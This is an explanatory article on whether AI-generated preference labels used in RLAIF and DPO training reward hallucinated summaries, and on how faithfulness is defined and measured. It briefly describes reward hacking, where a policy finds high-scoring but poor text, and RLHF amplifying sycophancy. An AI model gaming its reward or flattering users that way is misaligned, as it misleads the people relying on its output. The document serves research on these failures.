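# Does AI Preference Feedback Reward Faithful Summaries or Fluent Hallucinations?

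## How does an AI model's choice between two summaries become a training signal?

Abstractive summarization means shortening a text by writing new sentences instead of copying sentences from it. Large language models write abstractive summaries that read well, but because they write their own sentences, they can also introduce statements that the source contradicts or does not support. Researchers call these statements hallucinations. A summary is faithful when the source supports every statement in it.

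Developers often train summarization models on comparisons. A judge reads a document and two summaries of it and picks the better one, and training then makes the model more likely to write summaries like those the judge picked. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) established this approach with human judges. It collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and used them for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model makes the choices instead. *Constitutional AI* (Anthropic, 2022) introduced RLAIF to make a chatbot less harmful, and *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) applied it to summaries of Reddit posts. RLAIF is appealing in large part because AI labels cost less. Lee and colleagues estimated about 6 cents for an AI label and 67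 cents for a human one.

An invented example shows what can go wrong.

> Post: My landlord told me on Monday that he is selling the house. My lease runs until August. He wants to bring buyers through this weekend and I don't know if I have to let them in.
>
> Plain summary: Landlord is selling the house and wants viewings this weekend. Lease runs until August. Do I have to let buyers in?
>
> Smooth summary: My landlord is selling the house because he can no longer afford the repairs, and he wants to bring buyers through this weekend. My lease runs until August, so I'm wondering whether I have to let them in.

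The post gives no reason for the sale. The smooth summary is longer, flows better and invents one.

### From a prompt to a label

The AI labeler chooses between the two summaries, and the policy is the model being trained. In Lee and colleagues' main experiments, the labeler was Google's language model PaLM 2 Large, and the policy was the smallest PaLM 2 model, which had already been trained on Reddit summaries. The labeler's prompt contains instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, the post and the two summaries, and it ends with "Preferred Summary=".

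Lee and colleagues wrote two sets of instructions. In the short set, they ask only which summary is better. The detailed set resembles the rules given to human annotators and lists coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. It defines an accurate summary as one that "doesn't say things that aren't in the article", so the invented repairs ought to count against the smooth summary. But the instructions do not rank accuracy above the other criteria, and the smooth summary may well be judged more coherent.

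The labeler can also write out its reasoning before it answers. The researchers first ask it to explain which summary is better, then add the explanation to the prompt and ask for the choice. This reasoning does not guarantee that the labeler checks the summaries against the source. In one case that Lee and colleagues print, the labeler counted a hallucination as a merit. The post describes kittens with an unnamed parasite, but one of the two summaries says that they had Giardia. The labeler preferred that summary and called it accurate. When the researchers sampled a second explanation with more randomness, the labeler attributed the Giardia diagnosis to the other summary and praised it as better coverage.

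Lee and colleagues compute the label from probabilities rather than from a written verdict. They take the probabilities that the labeler will continue the prompt with "1" or with "2" and rescale them to add up to one. If the labeler puts probability 0.56 on "1", 0.14 on "2" and the rest on other words, the rescaled probability of "1" is 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.14) = 0.8.

Language models often favor a summary because of its position, so the researchers run every pair in both orders and average the results. Suppose the labeler gives the smooth summary 0.8 when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second. The label is then 0.7 in favor of the smooth summary. If the labeler followed position alone, giving 0.9 to whichever summary came first, each summary would average 0.5, leaving no preference to train on. Averaging cannot remove a preference for length or polish, because a summary keeps those qualities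 in either position.

### From a label to a reward

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each summary, and the labels cover only pairs. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the post, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two summaries, and the left side is the probability $P$ that the labeler prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The reward $r(x,y)$ is a number that represents the quality of summary $y$ of post $x$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, which equals $\ln(P/(1-P))$. For the landlord pair, the label implies that the reward for the summary with the invented repairs is $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or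 about 0.85, higher than the reward for the faithful one.

A second network, the reward model, learns to produce such numbers for summaries that no one has compared. It is a language model with an added layer that outputs a single score. Training adjusts it to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_D\big[\log \sigma(\Delta_\phi)\big], \qquad \Delta_\phi = r_\phi(x,y^+) - r_\phi(x,y^-)$$

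The reward model has adjustable parameters $\phi$ and gives each summary a score $r_\phi$. Each labeled pair in the collection $D$ has a chosen summary $y^+$ and a rejected summary $y^-$, and $\Delta_\phi$ is the gap between their scores. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs in $D$. The loss falls as the chosen summary's score rises above the rejected one's.

That formula treats each choice as certain. With a label such as 0.7, Lee and colleagues use a version that keeps the doubt. Write $p$ for the label and $\Delta$ for the score of the smooth summary minus the score of the plain one:

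$$-\big[\,p \log \sigma(\Delta) + (1-p)\log(1-\sigma(\Delta))\,\big]$$

With $p = 0.7$, the loss is smallest when $\sigma(\Delta) = 0.7$, which again means a gap of 0.85. If the researchers rounded the label up to 1, the loss would keep falling as the gap widened, and a hesitant preference for the invented repairs would train the reward model in the same way as a confident one. *Constitutional AI* reports that unrounded labels gave much better results. It also reports that written reasoning pushes the labeler's probabilities close to 0 or 1, because the explanation usually names a winner. The Anthropic team therefore clamped the probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent, which would lower the landlord label to 0.6 and the gap to about 0.41.

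### From a reward to a new policy

The policy now writes summaries of many posts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring summaries more likely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective as

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

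where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy writes summary $y$ for post $x$. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has drifted from that copy: it is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own summaries, and it is zero when the two models agree. The number $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It stops the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps the summaries close to those on which the reward model learned to score. Without it a policy can find text that scores highly and reads badly, a form of reward hacking. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a recent review, still presents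 reward learning followed by this penalized optimization as the usual course.

A small reward gap can change the policy a lot. The optimal policy under this objective multiplies the starting model's odds of writing one summary rather than another by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the reward gap between them. In the landlord example, the gap is 0.85, so the odds of the smooth summary over the plain one rise by a factor of 2.3 when $\beta = 1$ and about 4,800 when $\beta = 0.1$. Real training runs stop well short of this optimum, but they shift the odds in the same direction, and a weaker penalty allows a larger shift.

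The reward is also a single score, given at the end for the whole summary. The clause about the repairs therefore gets the same reward as the true clauses around it, and the score does not indicate which clause the source fails to support.

Rafailov and colleagues showed that developers can skip the reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the policy on the labeled pairs with the loss

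$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_D\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y^+) - \hat r(x,y^-)\big)\big], \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

in which the other symbols keep their meaning and $\hat r$ is an implicit reward that takes the place of the reward model's score. A summary has a high implicit reward when the policy is more likely to write it than the starting model was. At the outset the policy and the reference are identical, so every implicit reward is zero. If the smooth summary is the chosen one, the first update raises the probability of its text, repairs included, and lowers the probability of the faithful text.

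Standard DPO also rounds labels. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) points out that this rounding drives the implicit reward gap between the two summaries toward infinity. Its labels for Reddit summaries come from PaLM 2 Large, obtained much as Lee and colleagues obtained theirs. If the loss keeps the soft label instead, training stops widening the gap once the policy's implied preference matches that label, which is 0.7 here.

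### Scoring summaries during training

Lee and colleagues also tried a variant without stored pairs, which they call direct RLAIF. One weakness of a reward model is that it learns from summaries by the starting policy. As training changes the policy, the reward model has to score text unlike anything it has seen. In direct RLAIF the labeler itself reads each new summary and rates it from 1 to 10. The reward is the average rating, weighted by the probability that the labeler gives to each number:

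$$s(y\mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid y,x)$$

where $P(i\mid y,x)$ is the rescaled probability of the rating $i$. A labeler split evenly between 8 and 9 on the smooth summary gives it 8.5. If the same labeler is split between 7 and 8 on the plain summary, that one gets 7.5. After rescaling to a range from −1 to 1, these scores replace the reward model's output in the objective above.

This setup never shows the labeler the plain and smooth summaries side by side, so no contrast draws attention to the added cause. The scoring prompt in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* also gives fewer instructions than the detailed labeling prompt. It asks for a rating of quality, from "awful" to "perfect", and does not mention accuracy.

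Newer systems apply the same principle with a different kind of judge. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) train a language model to judge answers that they can check, then use its written comparisons of several responses as the reward for another model. They argue that a reward model that outputs only a number is easier to exploit because it does not reason before it scores. Their tasks are mathematics, physics and following instructions, where invented detail is a different problem than in a summary.

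### A choice without its reason

The losses above include the post, the two summaries and the label, but not the reason for the label. The labeler might have preferred the smooth summary because it reads well, because it treated the invented details as part of the post, or because it detected them but gave them little weight. In all three cases the label is 0.7 and the update is the same. A written explanation can affect the label but does not enter the loss. Training for AI judges often ignores reasons too. According to *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026), the dominant method rewards a judge only for reaching the right verdict and leaves any written rationale in the training data unused.

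An AI labeler can be good at spotting hallucinations and still prefer summaries that contain them. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 21 language models to choose between responses and, separately, to compare the same responses on 87 attributes such as clarity and correctness. Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9 percent of the attribute comparisons (excluding two judges with a severe position bias). Agreement was 89.2 percent on which response hallucinated more, but only 64.2 percent on factual accuracy. The judges therefore sometimes perceived the responses differently, but much of their disagreement over winners came from how heavily each one weighted the attributes.

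A reward model can infer some of the missing reasons for these choices from many pairs, if hallucinated summaries lose often enough. What it learns depends on the pairs in the data. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) sorts preference pairs by whether the chosen and rejected responses are each factual. Its labels concern errors about the world, but the same sorting works equally well for faithfulness to a source.

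| Chosen summary | Rejected summary | What the pair rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Faithful | Some other quality, such as coverage or flow |
| Hallucinated | Hallucinated | Some other quality, in a text that still contains a hallucination |
| Faithful | Hallucinated | Faithfulness over hallucination |
| Hallucinated | Faithful | Hallucination over faithfulness |

A pair directly rewards hallucination over faithfulness only when the winner is hallucinated and the loser is faithful, as in the landlord pair. Chaduvula and colleagues call this the "critical failure case", and their method swaps the two labels when it occurs.

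A reward model can still learn to favor faithful summaries when the labeler sometimes picks the hallucinated one. Take 100 pairs, each with one faithful and one hallucinated summary that are otherwise alike. If the labeler picks the faithful summary in 60 pairs and the hallucinated one in 40, the best-fitting reward gap is $\ln(60/40)$, or about 0.41 in favor of faithfulness. Real summaries usually differ in other ways too, and if the hallucinated ones tend to be longer, the reward model may learn to reward length. Pairs of two faithful summaries can also do harm indirectly. A labeler that always picks the more detailed one teaches the reward model to reward detail, and a summarizer trained on that reward may invent details when the post is only three sentences long and has few true ones to add.

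The first question is how often labelers choose a faithful summary over a smoother one that is partly invented.

A labeler's accuracy does not by itself determine how training on its choices changes a model. In early experiments for *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a reward model outscored the project's language-model judge on a standard test but produced markedly worse models when its scores served as the labels. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) treats the step from labels to reward and the step from reward to policy as separate problems. The paper is about models that agree with a user's false beliefs, but its first theorem covers any trait of a response. The theorem gives each of the starting model's responses a weight that grows exponentially with its reward. At the optimum of the penalized objective, a trait becomes more common exactly when responses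 that have it carry more weight on average than those that lack it. A handful of hallucinated summaries with very high scores could therefore raise the hallucination rate even if the reward model gives faithful summaries higher scores on average. If the starting model's summaries almost never include an invented cause, training has little of that error to amplify.

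## What counts as an unfaithful summary?

Measuring how often an AI labeler picks the hallucinated summary requires a rule for which summaries count as hallucinated. The landlord's invented repairs clearly count. It is harder to classify a true fact that the post never mentions, or two facts from the post joined by a "because" that the tenant never wrote. Researchers classify such cases in several ways, and on one set of summaries the hallucination rate ranges from 53 to 73 percent depending on the rule.

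### Contradicted or added

An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one adds something the source neither states nor implies. In the landlord post, the lease ends in August, so "My lease runs until this weekend" is intrinsic, while the invented repairs are extrinsic.

The terms come from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), which defines them a little differently. In that paper, an intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the document, and an extrinsic one ignores the document altogether. The difference matters for a summary such as "My landlord is selling the house because my lease ends in August." Both facts are in the post, but the causal link is invented. That link is intrinsic by the 2020 definition because it misrepresents material from the post, but extrinsic under a test based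 on contradiction because the post does not rule it out. Neither definition counts paraphrases or sound inferences as hallucinations.

Maynez and colleagues took 500 BBC articles and asked three trained annotators to mark the hallucinated words in five one-sentence summaries of each. Four summaries came from models, and the fifth was the journalist's own introductory sentence. If we count only words that all three annotators marked, 73 to 79 percent of the model summaries contained a hallucination. Extrinsic hallucinations appeared in 63 to 72 percent of them and intrinsic ones in 17 to 20 percent. Among the journalists' sentences, 77 percent contained a hallucination, but only 7 percent contained an intrinsic one. BBC introductions often include facts that the rest of the article leaves out, and the models had trained on such introductions. The journalists' additions were presumably true,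 but over 90 percent of the models' extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. These models predate ChatGPT, so their error rates are now only of historical interest.

### Which part of the statement is wrong

Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, divided errors more finely. They started from a linguistic theory that describes an event as a predicate (what happens), its main participants, and circumstances such as time and place. They then added errors in how statements refer to each other and connect. Their main types look like this when applied to the landlord post:

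| Error | Faulty summary | Mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate | My landlord is buying the house. | He is selling it. |
| Entity | My landlord doesn't know if he has to let buyers in. | The tenant is the one who doesn't know. |
| Circumstance | My lease runs until this weekend. | It runs until August. |
| Reference | He wants to bring buyers through this weekend. They told me on Monday that the house is for sale. | "They" points to the buyers, but the landlord told the tenant. |
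| Link | My landlord is selling the house because my lease ends in August. | The post contains both facts but does not connect them. |
| Outside the article | My landlord is selling the house because he can no longer afford the repairs. | The post does not mention repairs. |

A seventh type covers sentences too ungrammatical to mean anything. Current models rarely write those in English, so *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) leaves grammar out of its own scheme.

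Three crowd workers judged each of the 4,942 sentences in the FRANK study. Their agreement on whether a sentence was wrong was 0.58, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When all three called a sentence wrong, their agreement on the type of error was only 0.39, so the counts of wrong sentences are more reliable than the counts of each type. The most common errors were wrong entities and references in summaries of about three sentences, and content from outside the article in one-sentence BBC summaries. *InFi-Check* (2026) still uses these categories, building training data for fact-checking models from six error types, and notes that a single sentence can contain several.

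### True, but not in the source

A BBC article quotes "Mr Juncker" on asylum policy. BART, a summarization model, expanded the name to "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The added title and first name are correct, but neither appears in the article. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) use this example in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* to argue that some hallucinations help the reader.

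They labeled 2,838 names, dates, numbers and other entities in 800 BART summaries. Of these, 15.5 percent were absent from the article but true, and 14.8 percent were absent and either false or impossible to confirm online. About half of the added entities were true, a far larger share than in the 2020 study. Part of the gap is probably because the earlier annotators judged whole summaries, which are harder to get right than single names, and called a summary factual only if they found support for everything in it.

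Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, put this kind of content in its own class, which they call Out-Dependent. Let $D$ be the document, $E$ the relevant world knowledge and $s$ a sentence in the summary. The symbol $\vDash$ means "logically implies", and $\neg s$ means "not $s$".

| Class | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | $D \vDash s$ | My lease runs until August. |
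| Contradicting | $D \vDash \neg s$ | My lease runs until this weekend. |
| Out-Dependent | $D \nvDash s$, but $E \cup D \vDash s$ | A buyer will have to honor my lease (where the law protects tenants in a sale). |
| Fabricated | $D \nvDash s$, $D \nvDash \neg s$ and $E \cup D \nvDash s$ | My landlord can no longer afford the repairs. |

A source-only check uses $D$. A world-knowledge check also uses $E$, and the two can give opposite verdicts. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a passage which states that water has a smell. If a summary of that passage included the sentence "water is odorless", the sentence would be true but unfaithful. The choice of check can also change which writer looks more reliable. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) found that human-written news stories about research papers scored below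 the average of five models on a source-only check, but their scores recovered when the check included outside knowledge.

Researchers disagree about whether a summary may include information that isn't in the article. Maynez and colleagues accept such additions if they are true and improve the summary. One objection is that a reader who has only the summary cannot tell a true addition, such as Juncker's real title, from an invented one. The terminology is also confusing, because Pagnoni and colleagues write of "factuality" but use the article as the only standard of truth.

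A study of AI preferences has to state its standard of faithfulness, because the standard determines what a preference label rewards. Suppose the labeler prefers a summary that gives Juncker's full title, which is not in the source, to an otherwise identical one that says "Mr Juncker". Under a source-only standard, the labeler has chosen hallucination over faithfulness. Under a standard that also accepts true facts from outside the source, both summaries are sound and the label rewards useful background. The accuracy rule in Lee and colleagues' detailed instructions is a source-only standard. The two standards should differ less for Reddit posts than for news, because outside sources rarely cover the personal details in a post.

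### How merging labels changes the rate

FaithBench is a collection of summaries by ten language models, with labels from human annotators. Bao and colleagues use four labels:

- **Unwanted:** a clear hallucination that the passage contradicts, or that neither the passage nor world knowledge supports. The invented repairs belong here.
- **Benign:** a clear hallucination that world knowledge, common sense or reasoning supports, so that a reader would accept it. The sentence about a buyer honoring the lease would qualify where it is true.
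- **Questionable:** a case on which people would disagree. "My landlord has buyers lined up for this weekend" might be one, since the post implies that buyers exist but not that they have agreed to come.
- **Consistent:** no hallucination.

To report one hallucination rate, researchers have to merge these labels. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, gave each of 750 FaithBench summaries the most severe label that a majority of its annotators supported. Their counts are 396 unwanted, 67 questionable, 84 benign and 203 consistent, which yield four different rates:

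| What counts as a hallucination | Summaries | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted only | 396 of 750 | 52.8% |
| Unwanted or questionable | 463 of 750 | 61.7% |
| Unwanted, questionable or benign | 547 of 750 | 72.9% |
| Unwanted only, after dropping questionable and benign summaries | 396 of 599 | 66.1% |

Tamber and colleagues use the last rule when they test detectors, while the original benchmark used the second. All four rates are high because FaithBench collects passages whose summaries automatic detectors had disagreed about, which also makes it an unusually hard test for them.

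Merging the three kinds of hallucination can also change how the models rank. In the original results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the fourth-lowest rate of the ten models (49 percent) when only unwanted hallucinations counted, but tied for seventh-lowest (84 percent) when all three kinds counted. In about a fifth of its summaries, the worst problem was a benign addition. A preference study would penalize a labeler for liking those summaries only if it treated benign additions as errors.

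The middle labels are also the least reliable. Agreement among the FaithBench annotators was 0.75 on the clear cases but fell to 0.58 when "questionable" was treated as a separate class. Ding and colleagues also found labeling mistakes. For example, every annotator passed a sentence that dated a Booker Prize shortlist to 2014, although the passage mentioned only the prize's 46th year.

The same problem affects newer models. Ding and colleagues annotated 2,044 sentences from summaries of FaithBench documents, including new summaries by GPT-5. About 6 percent of GPT-5's sentences contradicted the source or were fabricated. Another 16 percent were Out-Dependent or ambiguous, so a strict source-only check could mark up to 22 percent as unfaithful.

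### Faithful summaries can still be bad

"My landlord is selling the house and my lease runs until August" is faithful but omits the question the tenant wanted answered. "My landlord is selling, and my lease only runs until August" gives the same facts, but "only" suggests that the tenant fears losing the home. "My landlord told me something on Monday" is accurate but too vague to be useful. All three would probably score 100 percent on the usual measure of faithfulness, the share of a summary's sentences that the source supports. A labeler still has good reason to reject them, and it may choose a fuller summary that contains an invention. Because the label doesn't record the reason, a study needs separate judgments of faithfulness and coverage.

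Omission is hard to define without knowing what the reader needs. Ramnath and colleagues annotated 192 summaries, written by Llama 3.3 70B, of conversations between people and an AI assistant. Thirty percent of the summaries missed at least one whole turn of the conversation, and 73 percent missed at least one detail, though the researchers call it unrealistic to expect a summary to include every detail. They also mark "viewpoint distortion", which occurs when a summary presents a speaker's claim as fact. By that rule, even "Landlord is selling the house" is flawed, because the post being summarized reports only that the landlord told the tenant so. The researchers classify this error separately from hallucination because it matters little in casual settings but a great deal in others, such as a bank's record of a client call.

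Studies differ on whether omissions count as hallucinations. *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries* (2026) treats "removal" as a type of hallucination, so its totals are not comparable with totals that exclude omissions. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) counts omissions separately. It found no hallucinations or distortions across 75 answers from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to questions about research papers, but on questions about methods the models often left out points that experts had raised, such as sample size. It also separately counts additions that the source paper supports but the experts did not mention, which could have been mistaken for hallucinations if the models' answers had been compared only with the experts' answers.

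### Errors that a labeler is likely to miss

In recent annotation studies, models add material more often than they contradict the source. Ding and colleagues classed 15 percent of all sentences as unfaithful, and about four-fifths of those were fabrications. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) found content that annotators could not check against the source in 20 percent of short highlights and content that contradicted it in 7 percent. Both figures are probably too high, because experts who reviewed a sample found no real error in slightly over half of the marked passages. *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026) covers a task close to summarization, rewriting citizens' contributions to a public consultation. In 100 rewrites that needed correction, 72 percent of the errors were analysis or conclusions absent from the original, even though the prompt had told the models to add nothing. In the conversations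 that Ramnath and colleagues studied, such additions clustered at the end of the summary, where the model tended to add its own comment.

A wrong date should be the easiest error to notice, because the labeler can find the conflicting date in the source. An added claim conflicts with no sentence in the source, so the labeler has to search the whole source to confirm that the claim isn't there. A slight change of meaning may be even harder to notice, because almost every word matches, as when "wants to bring buyers through" becomes "insists on bringing buyers through."

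The results in *DIAL-SUMMER* partly fit this reasoning. *DIAL-SUMMER* gave AI judges a definition and examples of one error type at a time and asked whether each summary contained it. The table shows balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty summaries the judges caught and the share of sound ones they passed. Guessing would score 50 percent.

| Error | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
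| Added explanation or background | 72.9% | 73.2% |
| Words attributed to the wrong speaker | 70.8% | 72.9% |
| Facts from the conversation wrongly linked | 68.8% | 54.1% |
| Invented remarks by a speaker | 62.8% | 64.7% |
| Changed meaning | 55.0% | 51.6% |

Both judges performed close to chance on changed meaning, which includes exaggerations and questions turned into statements. Ramnath and colleagues suspect the judges accept shifts in meaning that the study's fairly strict annotators marked. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) tested detectors on 6,461 examples, over half of them summaries, and also found that even the most capable detector failed on subtle unsupported content. Heavy rewording makes faithfulness harder to judge for people too. In *FEQA* (2020), annotators agreed less when summaries departed further from the source's wording.

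AI judges may also miss true additions because they don't detect when they are using their own knowledge. Ding and colleagues suggest this explanation for why the judges they tested mostly passed Out-Dependent sentences as faithful, even though the prompt defined that category. For example, an AI labeler that has learned Juncker's title may not detect that the article omits it.

The judges in these tests knew what to look for. An AI labeler asked only which of two summaries is better isn't told to check for a changed verb or an added cause, so it will probably miss more of these errors.

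## How do automatic metrics check a summary against its source?

Human annotation is slow and expensive, so researchers often use software to compare a summary with its source. Older scores cannot do this. ROUGE, the standard one since 2004, counts the words and short word sequences that a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. Suppose the reference is the plain landlord summary, and a model copies it but writes that the lease runs until October. The model's summary still matches 20 of the 21 words and 18 of the 20 pairs of neighboring words. A faithful summary in different words would score much lower. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, point out that such scores weigh all words equally, so adding "not" to a sentence barely changes its score even though it reverses the meaning.

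Newer metrics compare the summary with the source itself. Entailment metrics estimate whether the source implies each sentence of the summary. Question-answering metrics check whether the same questions can be answered the same way from both texts. Many researchers now give both texts to a large language model and ask it whether the summary is faithful to the source.

### Does the source imply each sentence?

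Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither, which is called neutral. A trained model assigns a probability to each of these three answers. The premise "My lease runs until August" entails "My lease does not end in July" and contradicts "My lease runs until this weekend." It is neutral toward "My landlord can no longer afford the repairs."

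A contradiction corresponds to an intrinsic hallucination, and a neutral result corresponds to an extrinsic one. Entailment metrics usually score the probability of entailment and treat the other two results alike, because a metric that checked only for contradictions would not flag the invented repairs.

Early attempts to check summaries with NLI models did little better than chance. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) traced the failure to text length, because NLI models are trained on pairs of single sentences and researchers had been giving them whole articles. In one example, a model gave a 0.91 probability that a document entailed a three-sentence summary, although nothing in the document supported the last sentence.

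SummaC instead splits both texts into sentences and scores every pair. Here is how that might look for a summary of the landlord post, with invented scores:

| Sentence in the post | "My landlord is selling the house." | "He wants to bring buyers through this weekend." | "He can no longer afford the repairs." |
|---|---|---|---|
| My landlord told me on Monday that he is selling the house. | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
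| My lease runs until August. | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| He wants to bring buyers through this weekend and I don't know if I have to let them in. | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| Best support | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

For each summary sentence, SummaC keeps the highest score in the column, then averages these values:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\max_{i} E_{ij} = \frac{0.95 + 0.90 + 0.10}{3} = 0.65$$

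where $E_{ij}$ is the probability that source sentence $i$ entails summary sentence $j$, and $N$ is the number of summary sentences.

The average hides the fabricated sentence. Three sentences with middling support of 0.65 each would get the same score, and a faithful but heavily reworded summary whose sentences score 0.60 each would rank below the one with the fabrication. In a longer summary with seven more sentences at 0.95 each, the average would rise to 0.86 even with the fabricated sentence still included. Using the lowest score instead would give the summary 0.10, but a single mistaken low score would then give a faithful summary a low score too. Removing an unsupported sentence does at least raise the average, from 0.67 to 0.985 in Laban and colleagues' own example.

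Keeping only the best score is also risky, because one wrongly high probability among dozens decides the result. A second version of SummaC therefore sorts all the scores for a summary sentence into 50 bins and uses a small trained network to turn their distribution into one number. It still averages these numbers across the summary's sentences.

Both versions have trouble with a summary sentence that combines several source sentences. "My landlord is selling the house and wants to bring buyers through this weekend" is faithful, but no single sentence in the post entails all of it. Laban and colleagues also tried scoring two source sentences at a time, which worked about as well as scoring one at a time. That would not help with the landlord post, because the two facts are in its first and third sentences.

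### Longer passages and harder training examples

AlignScore, a metric that Zha and colleagues published in 2023, keeps SummaC's method of taking the best score and averaging. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes AlignScore as splitting the source into passages of about 350 words instead of single sentences, so the model can combine neighboring sentences. Its training set has 4.7 million examples, against about 370,000 for the NLI model in SummaC, and covers question answering, fact verification and summarization as well as NLI.

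*MiniCheck* argues that checkers still overlook individual facts within a sentence and struggle to combine evidence. In one of its examples, a one-sentence summary of an interview reports that some airlines call both weather and labor problems uncontrollable, and that experts disagree. The expert in the interview accepts the weather excuse and rejects only the labor one. Most of the sentence is right, so a checker that relies on overall resemblance to the source will probably pass it.

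The MiniCheck team built 14,000 training examples on which this shortcut fails. For half of them, the team split a claim into facts, and GPT-4 wrote two sentences for each fact that supported it only when combined. GPT-4 then combined all the sentences into a document and wrote other versions that left out one of the two sentences for a fact. The team discarded the 53 percent of these versions that still supported the claim and kept the rest as unsupported examples. One claim was that the Tijuana Stadium holds 3,000 people. The supporting document gives an original capacity of 1,500 and mentions a renovation that doubled it, while another version omits the doubling. For the other half, the team took real news passages and summary sentences, deleted sentences from the passages one at a time, and rechecked each fact.

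These examples amount to less than 0.3 percent of AlignScore's training data, yet further training on them improved AlignScore. However, in a small sample, their automatic labels matched the researchers' consensus only about 80 percent of the time.

The largest of the original MiniCheck models reads passages of about 500 words and checks each summary sentence separately. In the landlord example, it could therefore flag the sentence about repairs, which an average over all the sentences could hide. It does not show which words in a sentence are wrong.

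### Do the two texts give the same answers?

QAGS, the metric that Wang and colleagues introduced, works in four steps:

1. Software picks ten names and noun phrases from the summary to serve as answers.
2. A language model writes questions that these phrases would answer. QAGS drops duplicates and questions that the summary itself cannot answer, then keeps the 20 most probable.
3. A question-answering model answers each question twice, once from the source and once from the summary, by copying a span of text.
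4. QAGS scores each pair of answers by the words they share, from 0 for none to 1 for all, and averages the scores.

QAGS works well on wrong names and places. One news article reported that Usman Khan had attacked people at Fishmongers' Hall in London. A generated summary called the attacker Faisal Khan and placed the attack in a Cambridge University building. Questions about the name and the place had different answers in the two texts, so QAGS detected both errors.

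Counting shared words is a crude comparison, though. "Usman Khan" and "Faisal Khan" are different names, but they score 0.5 because they share one word of two. Another question was where scientists had found some mummified birds. The article's answer was "six separate catacombs" and the summary's was "ancient Egypt". Both were correct, but they scored 0 because they share no words.

A metric can miss a real error if the question is badly chosen. In the smooth landlord summary, the phrase "the repairs" might lead to the question "What can the landlord no longer afford?" The post contains no answer, so the metric detects the invented claim. But the phrase "my landlord" might lead to "Who is selling the house because he can no longer afford the repairs?" A model reading the post could well answer "my landlord". That matches the summary's answer, so the metric gives full marks even though the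 question itself contains the invented claim.

*QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes this kind of failure, in which the same phrase appears in both texts but in different contexts. Its metric adds a check on whether the source can answer each question, and scores the question 0 if it cannot. The paper also tests alternatives for every other step. Building questions around noun phrases worked better than building them around names, partly because the summaries contained only about three names each but more than ten noun phrases. To compare answers, the metric replaces counting shared words with a model trained on 40,000 human judgments, which can recognize a paraphrase.

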